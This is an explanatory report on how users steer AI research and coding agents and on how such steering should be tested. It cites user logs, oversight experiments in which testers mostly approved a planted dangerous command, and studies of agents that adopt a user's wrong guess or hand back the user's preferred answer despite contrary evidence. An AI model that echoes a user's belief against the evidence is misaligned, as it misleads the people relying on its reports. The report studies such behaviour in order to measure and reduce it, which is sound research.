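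Haddad and colleagues also followed the same users as they gained experience. Broad requests to explore a topic fell from 61 percent of first queries to 53 percent of queries after the tenth, while requests that specified a research method rose from 42 to 47 percent. Between their first and fourth queries, ScholarQA users became 27 percent more likely to open the evidence behind a claim. Users learned to ask more precisely at the start and check more at the end, the only two points at which ScholarQA let them act.

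ORKG ASK, a search tool for scientific papers run by a German national library, gave its users more control. They could filter papers by subject and add a column to the results that extracted a particular detail from every paper, such as the method. *Introducing ORKG ASK* (Oelen, Jaradeh and Auer, 2025) reports that between May 2024 and February 2025, users asked 67,949 questions but added only 723 filters (about one for every 94 questions) and 415 columns (one for every 164). As on Excite, users asked for more results far more often, over 12,000 times. Oelen and colleagues suggest that users added few columns because they were either satisfied with the standard ones or didn't understand the feature.

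### A coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides better evidence about steering during a run, because users can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) divides the work into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent.

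Experienced users also supervised individual actions less. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by their 750th session. These figures predate a change in August, when an automatic check replaced most permission requests by default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

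Many interruptions have nothing to do with the direction of the work. The February study sorted 500,000 of them by reason. Multiplying each reason's share by the interruption rates gives a rough idea of how often it occurs:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions | Share of turns, new users | Share of turns, experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
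| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

An experienced user therefore corrects the agent or gives it missing context in about 3 percent of turns, and changes what it is supposed to do in about 0.5 percent. These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The data on why people interrupt come from users of all levels, so the calculation assumes that beginners and experts interrupt for the same reasons. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the published ones cover only about two-thirds of the interruptions.

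A turn is also much shorter than a research run. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers roughly 400,000 sessions. If an experienced user has an independent 2.9 percent chance of interrupting each turn to supply context or a correction, about 11 percent of four-turn sessions would include at least one such interruption.

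Most steering in Claude Code happens between turns, when the user reads what the agent has done and writes the next message. In the same 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, and each message led to about ten actions. Users can therefore direct the agent a lot even if they rarely interrupt it. They have far fewer chances to steer between turns when a research agent works for 20 minutes and then delivers a finished report.

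Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened on complex tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent).

Coding also differs from research in that a programmer can run the code and see it fail, which tells them when to step in and roughly what to say. Anthropic acknowledges in its February study that this makes software unusually easy to supervise. The parent has no similar test to catch a report that is mistakenly about melatonin.

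### Why people give so little feedback

Two-thirds of Excite's users entered one query and left, and many had presumably found what they needed. The feedback link was mainly useful to the 6,000 or so who went further. If nearly all of the 804 sessions with feedback came from that group, about 13 percent of the group used the link, which is more encouraging than the 4 percent for all users.

But dissatisfied people often don't give feedback either, because they can leave instead. Among first-time Asta users, only 10 percent of those who ran into an error came back. Even when the first query worked, 47 percent didn't return. ORKG ASK's users rated its usability 65.7 out of 100, and some thought it didn't meet their requirements, yet they rarely used the controls that might have helped.

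Effort explains the low use of SearchWiki better than the low use of the other features. "More Like This" and a thumbs up each take one click, and people rarely used either. Deciding whether a result deserves the click probably takes more effort than clicking, and people often gain little from it. For example, a thumbs down on a ScholarQA report helped the developers, and perhaps a future user, but didn't produce a better report.

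Some people never notice a control or don't understand it. The 946 empty searches on Excite suggest that even the search button confused a fair number of people. Developers can fix this more easily than the other problems, so it is worth ruling out before concluding that users don't want to steer.

Not knowing what to say is probably a greater obstacle in research than in coding, because people often use research agents for subjects they don't know well, and a person who can't tell what has gone wrong can't write a useful correction. Data from Claude Code hints at this problem. When a session ran into trouble, people whom a model rated as novices at the task abandoned it 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The comparison is slightly circular, because one of the signs of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than the other way around.

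Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests, which might mean that they trusted the agent or that they had stopped reading the requests. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them, so they were evidently willing to object when the agent presented a decision about the direction of the work. The difference between the two rates doesn't reliably measure attention, because most permission requests were for harmless actions and plans contain more to disagree with. Plans also appear less often, and objecting to one has a clear effect on what the agent does next.

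This comparison is the most useful evidence here for designing a research agent. People seem to give feedback when the product shows them something specific and their answer will affect the result. An optional button beside a finished result meets neither condition. The plans that ChatGPT and Gemini show before a run come much closer to meeting both.

### Neglect or efficient monitoring

Low rates of steering could mean that people neglect the agent and accept whatever it produces, or that they monitor it efficiently and step in only when it isn't doing well.

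Anthropic favors the second reading for experienced users of Claude Code, who approve actions less often but interrupt more. The Decoder summarized the same figures by saying that these users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but 91 percent of their turns still run without interruption.

The rise has other possible causes. Someone who approves every action can object at the next request for permission, so they have little need to interrupt. When they turn the requests off, interrupting is the only way to object during a turn, so their interruption rate could rise even if they object less often overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have behaved differently from the start.

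An experiment with 1,053 paid testers supports the neglect reading, at least for routine approvals. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the result in an announcement that it was replacing manual approval. The testers also had to answer a stream of requests, a kind of supervision that experienced users tend to give up, so the experiment doesn't show how well people monitor an agent when they can choose when to look.

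To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know how the uninterrupted runs turned out. Suppose that users interrupt 90 of 1,000 research runs, and that 200 of the 1,000 have gone off course. The same total could come from very different behavior:

| | Off-course runs interrupted | Good runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient monitoring | 70 of 200 (35%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| Neglect | 18 of 200 (9%) | 72 of 800 (9%) |

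Under efficient monitoring, people mostly interrupt the runs that need it, while under neglect they interrupt for reasons unrelated to the quality of the search, such as impatience. Even the efficient users in this example miss 130 of the 200 bad runs, so people's actual behavior could easily fall between the two.

This table can't be filled in from usage logs alone, because only the user knows whether a run went off course. Researchers could ask users about a random sample of their finished reports, including those they never tried to correct, and record whether the users had opened the progress display. They could also plant a wrong turn in some runs, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and measure how many users noticed it and how soon.

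For research agents, neglect seems the more likely explanation until somebody does this, because monitoring works when problems are visible at a glance, and a search that has drifted can look as active and well run as one that hasn't.

### Clicks and other implicit signals

Search engines get little explicit feedback, so they also learn from what people do anyway, which is called implicit feedback. If the parent skips the first two results, opens the third and stays there for five minutes, the search engine can infer that the third page was probably the most useful. If the parent comes straight back and rewrites the query, the page probably wasn't useful. Jansen and colleagues similarly proposed in 1999 that Excite could look for pages similar to any result the user examined, instead of waiting for a click on "More Like This".

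Signals such as clicks take no extra effort from the user, so they are much more common than ratings. On PaperFinder, people clicked through to a paper from at least 15 percent of result lists, while across the two Asta tools they rated fewer than 2 percent of results. Haddad and colleagues used clicks as their main measure of success, partly because clicks were at least as good as a thumbs up at predicting whether a user would return.

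But each click carries little information. ScholarQA users clicked through to a paper from 5.5 percent of the reports that a language model rated good and 3.8 percent of those it rated poor. If half of all reports were good, a click would raise the chance that a report was good from 50 percent to only 5.5 / (5.5 + 3.8) = 59 percent. The absence of a click is even less informative. Search engines can get a reliable signal from such weak evidence by averaging over millions of people, which an agent working for one parent can't do.

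The meaning of a click also depends on the design of the page. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues found that people click more on some answers to Bing's clarifying questions just because of where those answers appear. On PaperFinder, clicks through to papers fell by 24 percent between a user's first and fourth queries, apparently because users learned to get what they needed from the summaries. A developer who measured success by clicks would have concluded that the tool was getting worse.

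A research agent removes most of these signals from the search, because the agent, rather than the user, reads the results. If the parent had run 80 searches by hand, the pages they opened, skipped and abandoned would have reflected what they wanted to know, whereas the agent's choices reflect its interpretation of the brief. If the agent has wrongly decided that the question is about light, it will open and read the melatonin pages. A search engine that learned from this behavior would return more such pages, which is pseudo-relevance feedback again, with the agent's choices in place of the top results.

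The agent can observe the parent's behavior again only when the report arrives. ScholarQA shows its reports with the sections closed, and in its logs, users skipped the introduction 43 percent of the time and opened sections out of order in more than half of reports. If the parent goes straight to the section on phone rules and never opens the one on screen light, a later run could give more space to phone rules. But people may open a source out of interest or doubt, and may leave a section closed because its one-sentence summary was enough. The agent would do better to ask the parent a question based on this behavior than to change the search on its own.

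## When the user's feedback narrows or misleads the search

More steering can make a report worse. In IDRBench, 19.9 percent of cases got worse when the agent could ask questions, even though the simulated user had seen the target report. A real user may also be mistaken about the subject or reject a direction that would have changed their mind. An agent that follows such feedback can please the user and still answer the question badly.

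### Searching for what the user already believes

A parent who already blames phones may type "why phones ruin teenagers' sleep" instead of asking whether they do. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this habit, with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote search terms to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9 to 34 percent of the terms leaned toward one answer, usually the one the person already believed. The correlation between people's prior beliefs and the slant of their search terms was weak, at 0.13 to 0.24. In another study, where people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8 percent of that group said they had worded the search to confirm their belief.

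The wording of a search matters because it affects which results come back. Researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterward, the two groups' average beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In another experiment, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Fifty-two percent of those who searched for benefits chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 percent of those who searched for risks.

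Those assigned phrases were more one-sided than the searches most people wrote themselves. Each extra point of prior belief predicted 0.64 points of belief afterward when people wrote their own caffeine searches, and 0.55 points when everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks", a real but modest difference.

People found it hard to correct for this themselves. A second search made no detectable difference, though only 130 people took part in that study. Asking people beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their view roughly halved the gap between the groups. Leung and Urminsky then broadened the results without changing people's searches. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got the most relevant answer, and half got an equally long answer that covered several perspectives. The second group ended up with a more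 positive view of aging (3.98 against 3.40) and rated the answers as no less useful or relevant. These experiments show that broader results change people's beliefs, but the researchers didn't measure whether those beliefs became more accurate.

Chat may strengthen people's habit of searching for support for what they already believe. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, using either web search or a GPT-4 chatbot. Both drew on the same balanced collection of documents. The share of queries that favored the person's existing view exceeded the share that opposed it by 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15 points with the chatbot and 16 points with a version of the chatbot that linked to its sources. People's stated attitudes and essays didn't differ significantly between the groups, but chat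 users later showed a stronger preference for an article they agreed with over one they didn't. In a second experiment, a chatbot slanted toward the user's view made queries even more one-sided.

Later field experiments point in different directions. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to learn about nutrition over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group learned less on average, and the researchers suggest that the chat format may have narrowed what people asked. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that AI answers broadened what people saw, based on 37,561 readers who searched *The Washington Post*'s website in autumn 2024. With an AI answer above the usual results, the average reader saw the equivalent of 5.6 topics instead of 4.6. That count includes answers that appeared on the screen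 even if nobody read them, and it doesn't measure whether readers saw more viewpoints on each topic.

### When the agent adopts the user's guess

A research agent writes most of its own queries, so it could make up for a user's slanted wording, but whether it does depends heavily on the model. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional people and events, with a small set of documents to search. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it.

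The incorrect guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by 42.0 points for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Four other models lost between 15 and 34 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Correct guesses generally helped.

A wrong guess from the user misled the models in different ways. It made Luna 55.5 percentage points less likely to retrieve any document that contradicted the guess. MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened such a document, but still seemed to give the user's answer in 45 percent of those runs. An instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer therefore had mixed effects, raising GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowering MiniMax's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened contrary evidence more often.

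The documents in this test were only about 18 words long, and the search engine matched keywords, so queries that included the guessed name tended to return documents about that name. The losses may be smaller with real web pages. Still, a parent who writes "I'm fairly sure phones are the problem" takes a risk they could avoid by leaving the sentence out.

### Unreliable judgments

Even a user with no preferred answer gives imperfect feedback, because relevance is hard to judge. In the 1990s, Ellen Voorhees, who worked on TREC, compared three assessors' judgments on nearly 50 topics. Any two assessors agreed on only 42 to 49 percent of the documents that at least one of them called relevant, and all three agreed on about 30 percent of those that any of them did. Agreement between pairs of assessors was similar in TREC's later test of relevance feedback.

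People also disagree about finished reports. Ai and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to judge reports from SteER and competing systems from the point of view of an invented user. Two students grading how well a report covered a point, on a scale from 0 to 2, gave the same grade about 66 percent of the time, even though both had the user's list of interests.

Voorhees found that the choice of assessor barely changed which search systems performed better, because the differences between assessors largely averaged out over many topics. Three labels from one user are too few for such differences to average out. Suppose the parent in the earlier example marks three pages as relevant, but one is a melatonin page that resembles those the parent rejected. The table shows how Rocchio's formula would then score the two unread pages.

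| Pages marked relevant | Wrong labels | Score of bedtime page | Score of hormone page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.55 |

If one of three labels is wrong, the bedtime page loses about three-quarters of its lead, but one wrong label among thirty hardly matters. This helps explain why document review, which uses thousands of labels, can still work with a careless reviewer.

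Extra labels cancel out errors only when the errors point in different directions. If the parent rejects every trial that found no benefit from removing phones, thirty labels will mislead the agent more consistently than three.

Experiments with simulated users mostly avoid this problem. In the tests of SteER, over 97 percent of the directions kept by the simulated user matched its interests. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that real people may contradict themselves, answer only part of a question or give up, but they have not yet tested SteER under those conditions.

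### How choices build on one another

Feedback can push a search off course because each choice affects what the agent reads and therefore what it offers next. Suppose the parent keeps a direction about the harm phones do and drops one about teenagers who sleep well despite them. The agent then draws its next options from pages about harm. The parent chooses among those, and after a few rounds every option is based on the assumption that phones are to blame.

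In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly early evidence can redirect an agent. They ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, in 108 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair started with the same query and the same collection of documents, but one search engine ranked supporting documents first and the other ranked opposing documents first. By the fourth round, the two runs were using different queries in 63.9 percent of pairs. In 49 percent of runs, the first two documents the agent read leaned a different way from the collection as a whole. A report based on such reading could cite every source correctly and still reach a misleading conclusion. No user took part in the study, but a user who favors one side can skew an agent's early reading much as a slanted ranking does.

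An agent may also be slow to abandon a line of search once it has started. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier searches and checked whether the agents then found the productive line of search. Qwen3-Next found it in 87 percent of runs when the earlier searches were neutral, but in only 23.5 percent when they had followed a dead end. Seven other models showed drops of between 4 and 17 percentage points, and another showed no drop.

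Offering a varied list of directions can help, since people can choose things they wouldn't have thought to ask for. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared ways of searching for live events and found that people did worse with chat alone than with ordinary filters. Chat users had to guess what the catalog contained, and the results reflected their guesses. People with both did about as well as those with filters alone.

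SteER's varied follow-up questions and wild card serve this purpose, and so does its bonus for neglected angles. SteER tags its findings by topic, and the bonus shrinks as it reuses a tag:

bonus for a tag = ε / (1 + √number of times used)

Here ε is a small constant. SteER's reward is ε for a topic it has never explored and ε/4 for one it has explored nine times. A separate reward for new information equals 1 minus the similarity between a branch's findings and the average of everything learned so far.

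As Ai and colleagues describe the procedure, the bonus and the reward raise a branch's utility in the pause rule but don't choose the directions. SteER therefore becomes less likely to ask about a branch that the user would probably reject and more likely to explore it anyway. A neglected angle can stay in the search because the user never gets the chance to remove it.

The researchers removed each feature in turn:

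| Version | Alignment | Focus | Depth | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SteER | 85.82 | 87.79 | 90.27 | 93.15 |
| No bonus for neglected angles | 84.98 | 85.17 | 89.86 | 92.60 |
| No reward for new information | 82.81 | 86.40 | 90.41 | 92.73 |
| No diverse candidates | 84.57 | 84.29 | 88.63 | 91.09 |

Without diverse candidates, focus fell by 3.99 percent and alignment by 1.46 percent. Variety seems to have helped SteER serve the user's interests, perhaps because similar directions keep returning the same evidence. The effects are small, though. Full SteER's focus score was 86.45 in the main comparison and 87.79 in this test, so a change of about a point may mean little.

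These scores also can't show whether variety protects users from their own bias. A report scores higher on alignment and focus when it matches the user's interests, and it can be deep and broad while leaving out the evidence against the user's view. SteER had the highest balance score in the main comparison, but the removal tests didn't measure balance.

Ai and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could reinforce a user's preconceptions, and they recommend diverse exploration as a safeguard. But covering different topics doesn't guarantee opposing views. A report could cover phones, laptops and televisions and blame all three. Two trials of removing phones might also use nearly the same words but reach opposite results. A measure based on similarity could treat the second trial as redundant, although it is the one the parent most needs to see. A more direct safeguard would be to include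 an option at every pause such as "Look for evidence that taking phones away doesn't help." Nobody has tested this in SteER.

### Setting the question and setting the answer

The parent might object that the report is theirs to narrow, and they would be right about its scope. Someone asking about phones on school nights doesn't need a chapter on the history of sleep research, and Leung and Urminsky point out that broader results can be a nuisance when someone just wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours.

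But the parent can limit the question without choosing its answer. A useful test is whether somebody could apply the instruction to a study without knowing what the study found.

| Sets the question | Sets the answer |
|---|---|
| Cover only ages 13 to 18 | Leave out the trials that found no benefit |
| Look for trials that took phones away at night | Look for proof that phones delay sleep |
| Leave out trials that didn't measure sleep | Leave out this trial, because its result can't be right |

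Suppose the agent finds six trials, of which four found that teenagers fell asleep earlier without their phones and two found no difference. If the parent rejects those two, the agent can truthfully write that every trial in its report found a benefit, but this would give the parent a false idea of the evidence.

Some instructions could belong in either column. "Ignore small trials" is a reasonable limit, but the parent may think of it only after a small trial gives an unwelcome result. The agent can apply the rule to all six trials and report which ones the rule excludes. If these include two of the favorable trials, the parent may reconsider.

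A user may also have a good reason to want a one-sided report, such as preparing for a debate. The agent can write it and label it as the case for one side. But most people who search narrowly have no such purpose. In the four experiments where Leung and Urminsky asked about this, only 5 to 11 percent said they were trying to confirm a belief. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84 percent were interested in a button for broader results, although people often ignore such controls in practice.

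An agent could therefore follow limits on scope and question feedback only when it seems to depend on what the studies found. It might ask the parent a question that takes seconds to answer, such as "You set aside two trials, and both found no difference. Is there a problem with how they were done, or should I keep them?" The report could also state what the parent excluded, so that other readers can take that into account.

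Checking only that a report includes both sides isn't enough. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing research agents, counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it includes statements both for and against. A report could pass this check by mentioning the two unfavorable trials in one dismissive sentence.

### People who have no say in the search

The parent is steering a report about a decision that mainly affects the teenagers. The parent's brief covers whether teenagers fall asleep earlier and keep to the rules, but not what they lose, such as late-night contact with a friend who is having a hard time. If the parent rejects research into those losses as irrelevant, the report can still score perfectly for alignment, because the score is based only on what the parent wanted.

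The parent is less entitled to a narrow report here, because they are also narrowing the evidence for a decision that affects other people. The problem grows with the number of people affected. A head teacher could use a similar report to set rules for a thousand students, and a health official could use one to advise a whole country.

The simplest remedy is to let the people affected contribute to the brief. A teenager could read the plan and add a sentence in less than a minute. When there are too many people to ask, the brief can require evidence on how each group would gain or lose, and the agent can keep that requirement even if later feedback favors other topics.

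Researchers could use SteER's existing test set to measure how much less useful a report becomes to one person when someone else steers it. For 75 of the 200 questions, the test set includes two or three invented users, each with their own list of interests. Researchers could take a report steered by one user and grade it against another user's list.

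## Testing whether steering worked

A claim that an agent is steerable implies that feedback changes the report and makes it better for the person who gave the feedback. A good report doesn't prove either, because the agent might have written an equally good one without feedback. Someone judging the claim needs to know who gave the feedback, what the testers compared the steered report with, and what their score measures.

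### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the user's points | How many of the wanted points the report addresses | Whether the report is true, and any wanted point that isn't on the list |
| Share of content on those points | How much of the report is relevant | Missing points, since a single relevant paragraph can score 100% |
| Similarity to a target report | How closely the report resembles one good answer | Other good answers |
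| Human preference | Which of two reports a reader would rather have | Errors the reader can't spot, and the asker's view if somebody else is reading |
| Cost in turns, tokens or minutes | What the user spends | Whether the result was worth it |

The first two measures need to be read together, because extra pages could raise a report's coverage while lowering its share of relevant content. Suppose the parent wants eight points covered, and the report covers six of them, but only 40 of its 100 main statements are about any of the eight. Its coverage is 75 percent and its share of relevant content is 40 percent.

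Small changes in how a measure is defined can also change which agent scores higher. SteER's narrow lead in focus came from counting the key points in each report. When Ai and colleagues counted sentences instead, SteER scored 78.5 and OpenAI's agent, with the full user profile, scored 80.6. They prefer key points because counting sentences penalizes reports for background and linking sentences. That is reasonable, but a lead that depends on this choice is weak evidence that SteER's reports are more focused.

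A language model usually grades the reports. Ai and colleagues compared their model's coverage grades with those of human readers and found a correlation of only 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averages over hundreds of reports may still be informative, but a single report's grade is weak evidence of its coverage.

Similarity scores can make two reports seem more alike than they are. IDRBench converts the cosine similarity of two reports' embeddings to a score with the formula (1 + cosine) / 2, so two reports with a cosine of 0, meaning no measured similarity, score 50 out of 100. A report that reaches the opposite conclusion to the target can also score well.

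The choice of target matters too. *Personalized Deep Research* (2026) uses documents the users wrote themselves, which ties the target to a real person. But Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* that this approach assumes an agent can't write anything better than the user did.

Neither SteER's tests nor IDRBench measured the user's time in minutes. The simulated replies in IDRBench averaged roughly 80 to 95 words. Someone who types 40 words a minute would need about two minutes for each, which is more than lightweight feedback should take. Ai and colleagues suggest measuring the time or number of turns until the user has a satisfactory answer.

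None of these measures shows whether feedback changed the search or only the writing. Liu and colleagues studied what agents do after the user leaves, including pairs of runs whose searches showed no overall difference between the two users. In 27 of the 28 pairs where the grader could read the advice in both reports, the advice still differed between the users in the expected direction. A tester therefore has to compare the queries as well as the reports.

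### Simulated users who have seen the answers

SteER's simulated user had the full profile and the list of points the grader would use. It kept the directions that helped cover those points and suggested new ones for points not yet covered. SteER's alignment score correlated strongly (0.81) with the share of useful directions the simulated user picked out. A real parent who recognized fewer useful directions would probably get a less suitable report.

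IDRBench instructed its simulated user to guide the agent toward a report "as similar as possible to the expected report", and to redirect questions about minor points to the report's main focus. In one example, the agent asks which kind of cost to cover, and the sample reply is that cost isn't the main concern and the user wants a comparison of techniques. A real user might just answer the question. The test may therefore reward an agent for asking anything, which could be one reason the number of rounds mattered so little.

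Feng and colleagues checked whether the simulated user was revealing the target report's content in its replies. On average, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the report was 4.6 words. A language model classified 97.9 percent of the replies as statements of preference and 2.1 percent as containing material that belonged in the report. Using a different model as the simulated user changed the average score by no more than about one point. Showing the simulated user a target report shortened to between 10 and 20 percent of its length lowered the scores of three agents by 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points.

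These checks show that the simulated user wasn't dictating the report, but it still has an advantage because it can reveal what the grader will look for without copying a word. For example, "I mainly want experiments that took phones away" is only a preference, but it is unusually useful from a user who has read the target. Shortening the report doesn't reduce this advantage much, since the short version keeps the main themes.

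The researchers' best evidence comes from two people who answered the agent's questions on ten tasks with Gemini-2.5-Pro. The average score was 71.25 without feedback, 76.76 with the people's answers and 78.42 with the simulated user's, so human answers seem to help too. But if results varied between tasks as much as in the main experiment, the true gain from human answers could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 10.5 points. The researchers also don't say whether the two people had read the target reports, and the two answered on behalf of an imagined user instead of asking their own questions.

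### What SteER's readers judged

Twelve graduate students compared reports from SteER with reports from other systems, seeing one of each side by side in random order. They made 58 valid comparisons, based on 20 pairings of a question with an invented user. They preferred SteER's report for its coverage of the user's interests in about 86 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the other system, and for staying on topic in about 83 percent.

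They also graded how well each report covered the user's points, from 0 to 2. SteER averaged 1.45 and the other systems 0.83. Grades for how easy the relevant material was to find, on a similar scale, averaged 1.53 for SteER and 0.85 for the others.

Several of the 58 comparisons concern the same case, so they are not fully independent. Even if they amounted to only 20 separate results, 17 wins out of 20 would put SteER's true win rate between 62 and 97 percent, so the preference for it is probably real. Two students judging the same pair of reports agreed on which had better coverage 82 percent of the time.

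However, the students judged reports that a simulated user had already steered, using the list that the simulated user had worked from, and did no steering themselves. Their judgments are evidence that SteER's reports fit the list better, but not that a person could have steered SteER to the same result or would have found the pauses worthwhile. Ai and colleagues used assigned profiles so that every system would be tested on the same tasks, and they acknowledge that people with their own questions might behave differently.

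### How simulated users compare with real ones

Researchers have compared simulated and real users most carefully in customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The same agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

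The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They were more polite than people, gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small trial, instructions based on these findings made one model's behavior more human in some ways but less realistic overall.

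Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it does with real users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared the two on 18 retail tasks, ranging from those an agent never completed with a simulated user to those it always did. With real users in the United States, the agent completed 31 percent of the tasks it had never completed in simulation and 39 percent of those it had completed 60 percent of the time. The simulation's average error was 12 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67 to 76 percent.

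*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results from 909 conversations about math tutoring and writing documents. When simulated users had profiles describing a person's background and writing style, their ratings of AI assistants correlated at about 0.7 with human ratings. This supports using simulated users to rank assistants, but it doesn't show that they measure the size of a gain correctly, because the correlation would be the same if they doubled every difference.

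In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared records of real and simulated users working with coding agents. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46 percent of 312 judgments, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But a simulated user can seem human and still accept work that a real user would reject.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing checks would catch such faults by giving simulated users ten of them, such as approving broken work, forgetting requirements or favoring one agent. Of four existing sets of checks, the best two detected six faults each, and the one from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. All four missed favoritism. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers had designed them with such faults in mind.

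These experiments cover shopping, tutoring, writing and coding. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to research tasks, so we can't correct SteER's score simply by subtracting 14 points. The gap could even be larger for research, because the customers in these tests knew what they wanted, while the parent may find out only by reading.

Balepur and colleagues conducted the closest study of real users with research agents. They interviewed 21 computer scientists who already used such agents and had each bring their own papers and questions. The agent, MyScholarQA, inferred a profile of each user from their papers, proposed changes to the report for the user to accept or edit, and then wrote it. Participants were satisfied with 73 percent of what they judged.

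Users' complaints about the items they disliked fell into nine common types that the researchers' automatic tests had missed. For example, some proposals would have narrowed the report too much, and some reports were too vague. The researchers then gave four language models the context and six examples, and asked them to predict which items a user had disliked. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would have been right two-thirds of the time. The study shows why real users should do the scoring, but it doesn't show how much steering helped them, because it had no unsteered reports for comparison.

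### A fair test

A fair test needs three reports on the same question from the same agent:

| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | The original request |
| Rerun | The original request and as much extra computing as the steered version, but no information from the user |
| Steered | The original request and the user's feedback |

The difference between the steered report and the rerun's report is the effect of the feedback. Without the rerun, a tester could mistake the benefit of more searching for the benefit of steering. If the agent pauses for questions, the rerun can pause at the same points and receive the reply "Use your own judgment."

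Sabharwal and colleagues came close to this design when they compared advice with an instruction to reflect. The effect of advice exceeded that of reflection by 12.9 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 11.3 for GPT-4.1 and 8.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. IDRBench had no such rerun, and a Claude report cost more than twice as much when the agent could ask questions, so Feng and colleagues warn that their result doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

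The rest of the test could work as follows:

1. Recruit people who have a question they need answered. Their questions will differ in difficulty, but that doesn't matter much if each person compares versions of a report on the same question.
2. Before the run, ask each person to write down what the answer is for and which points it should cover. Keep this list from the agent.
3. Let people give as much or as little feedback as they like, and record the minutes they spend reading and replying. Keep those who give none in the results. Leaving them out would measure steering only among people who are willing to do it.
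4. Show each person the reports in random order without saying which is which. People may recognize the one that followed their instructions, so the test can't be completely blind.
5. Have the asker grade each point on the list, add any that now seem important, and choose the most useful report. Ask whether the improvement was worth the time.
6. Have somebody else check the facts and sources. Also count the points that each version loses, since a revision with a high break rate can satisfy the latest request and still be worse.

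Scoring by the asker is slower than an automatic check, but the two can disagree badly. In the customer service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged that 71 percent of the conversations that failed the automatic check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were failures or only partly successful.

Most studies of real users leave out the comparison. Pan and colleagues, for example, encouraged participants to compare InterDeepResearch with what they remembered of their favorite research agent. Those agents differ from InterDeepResearch in many ways besides steering, and people's memories of earlier reports are unreliable.

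Simulated users are still useful because they are cheap and can repeat a test hundreds of times. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold.

### How many questions to test

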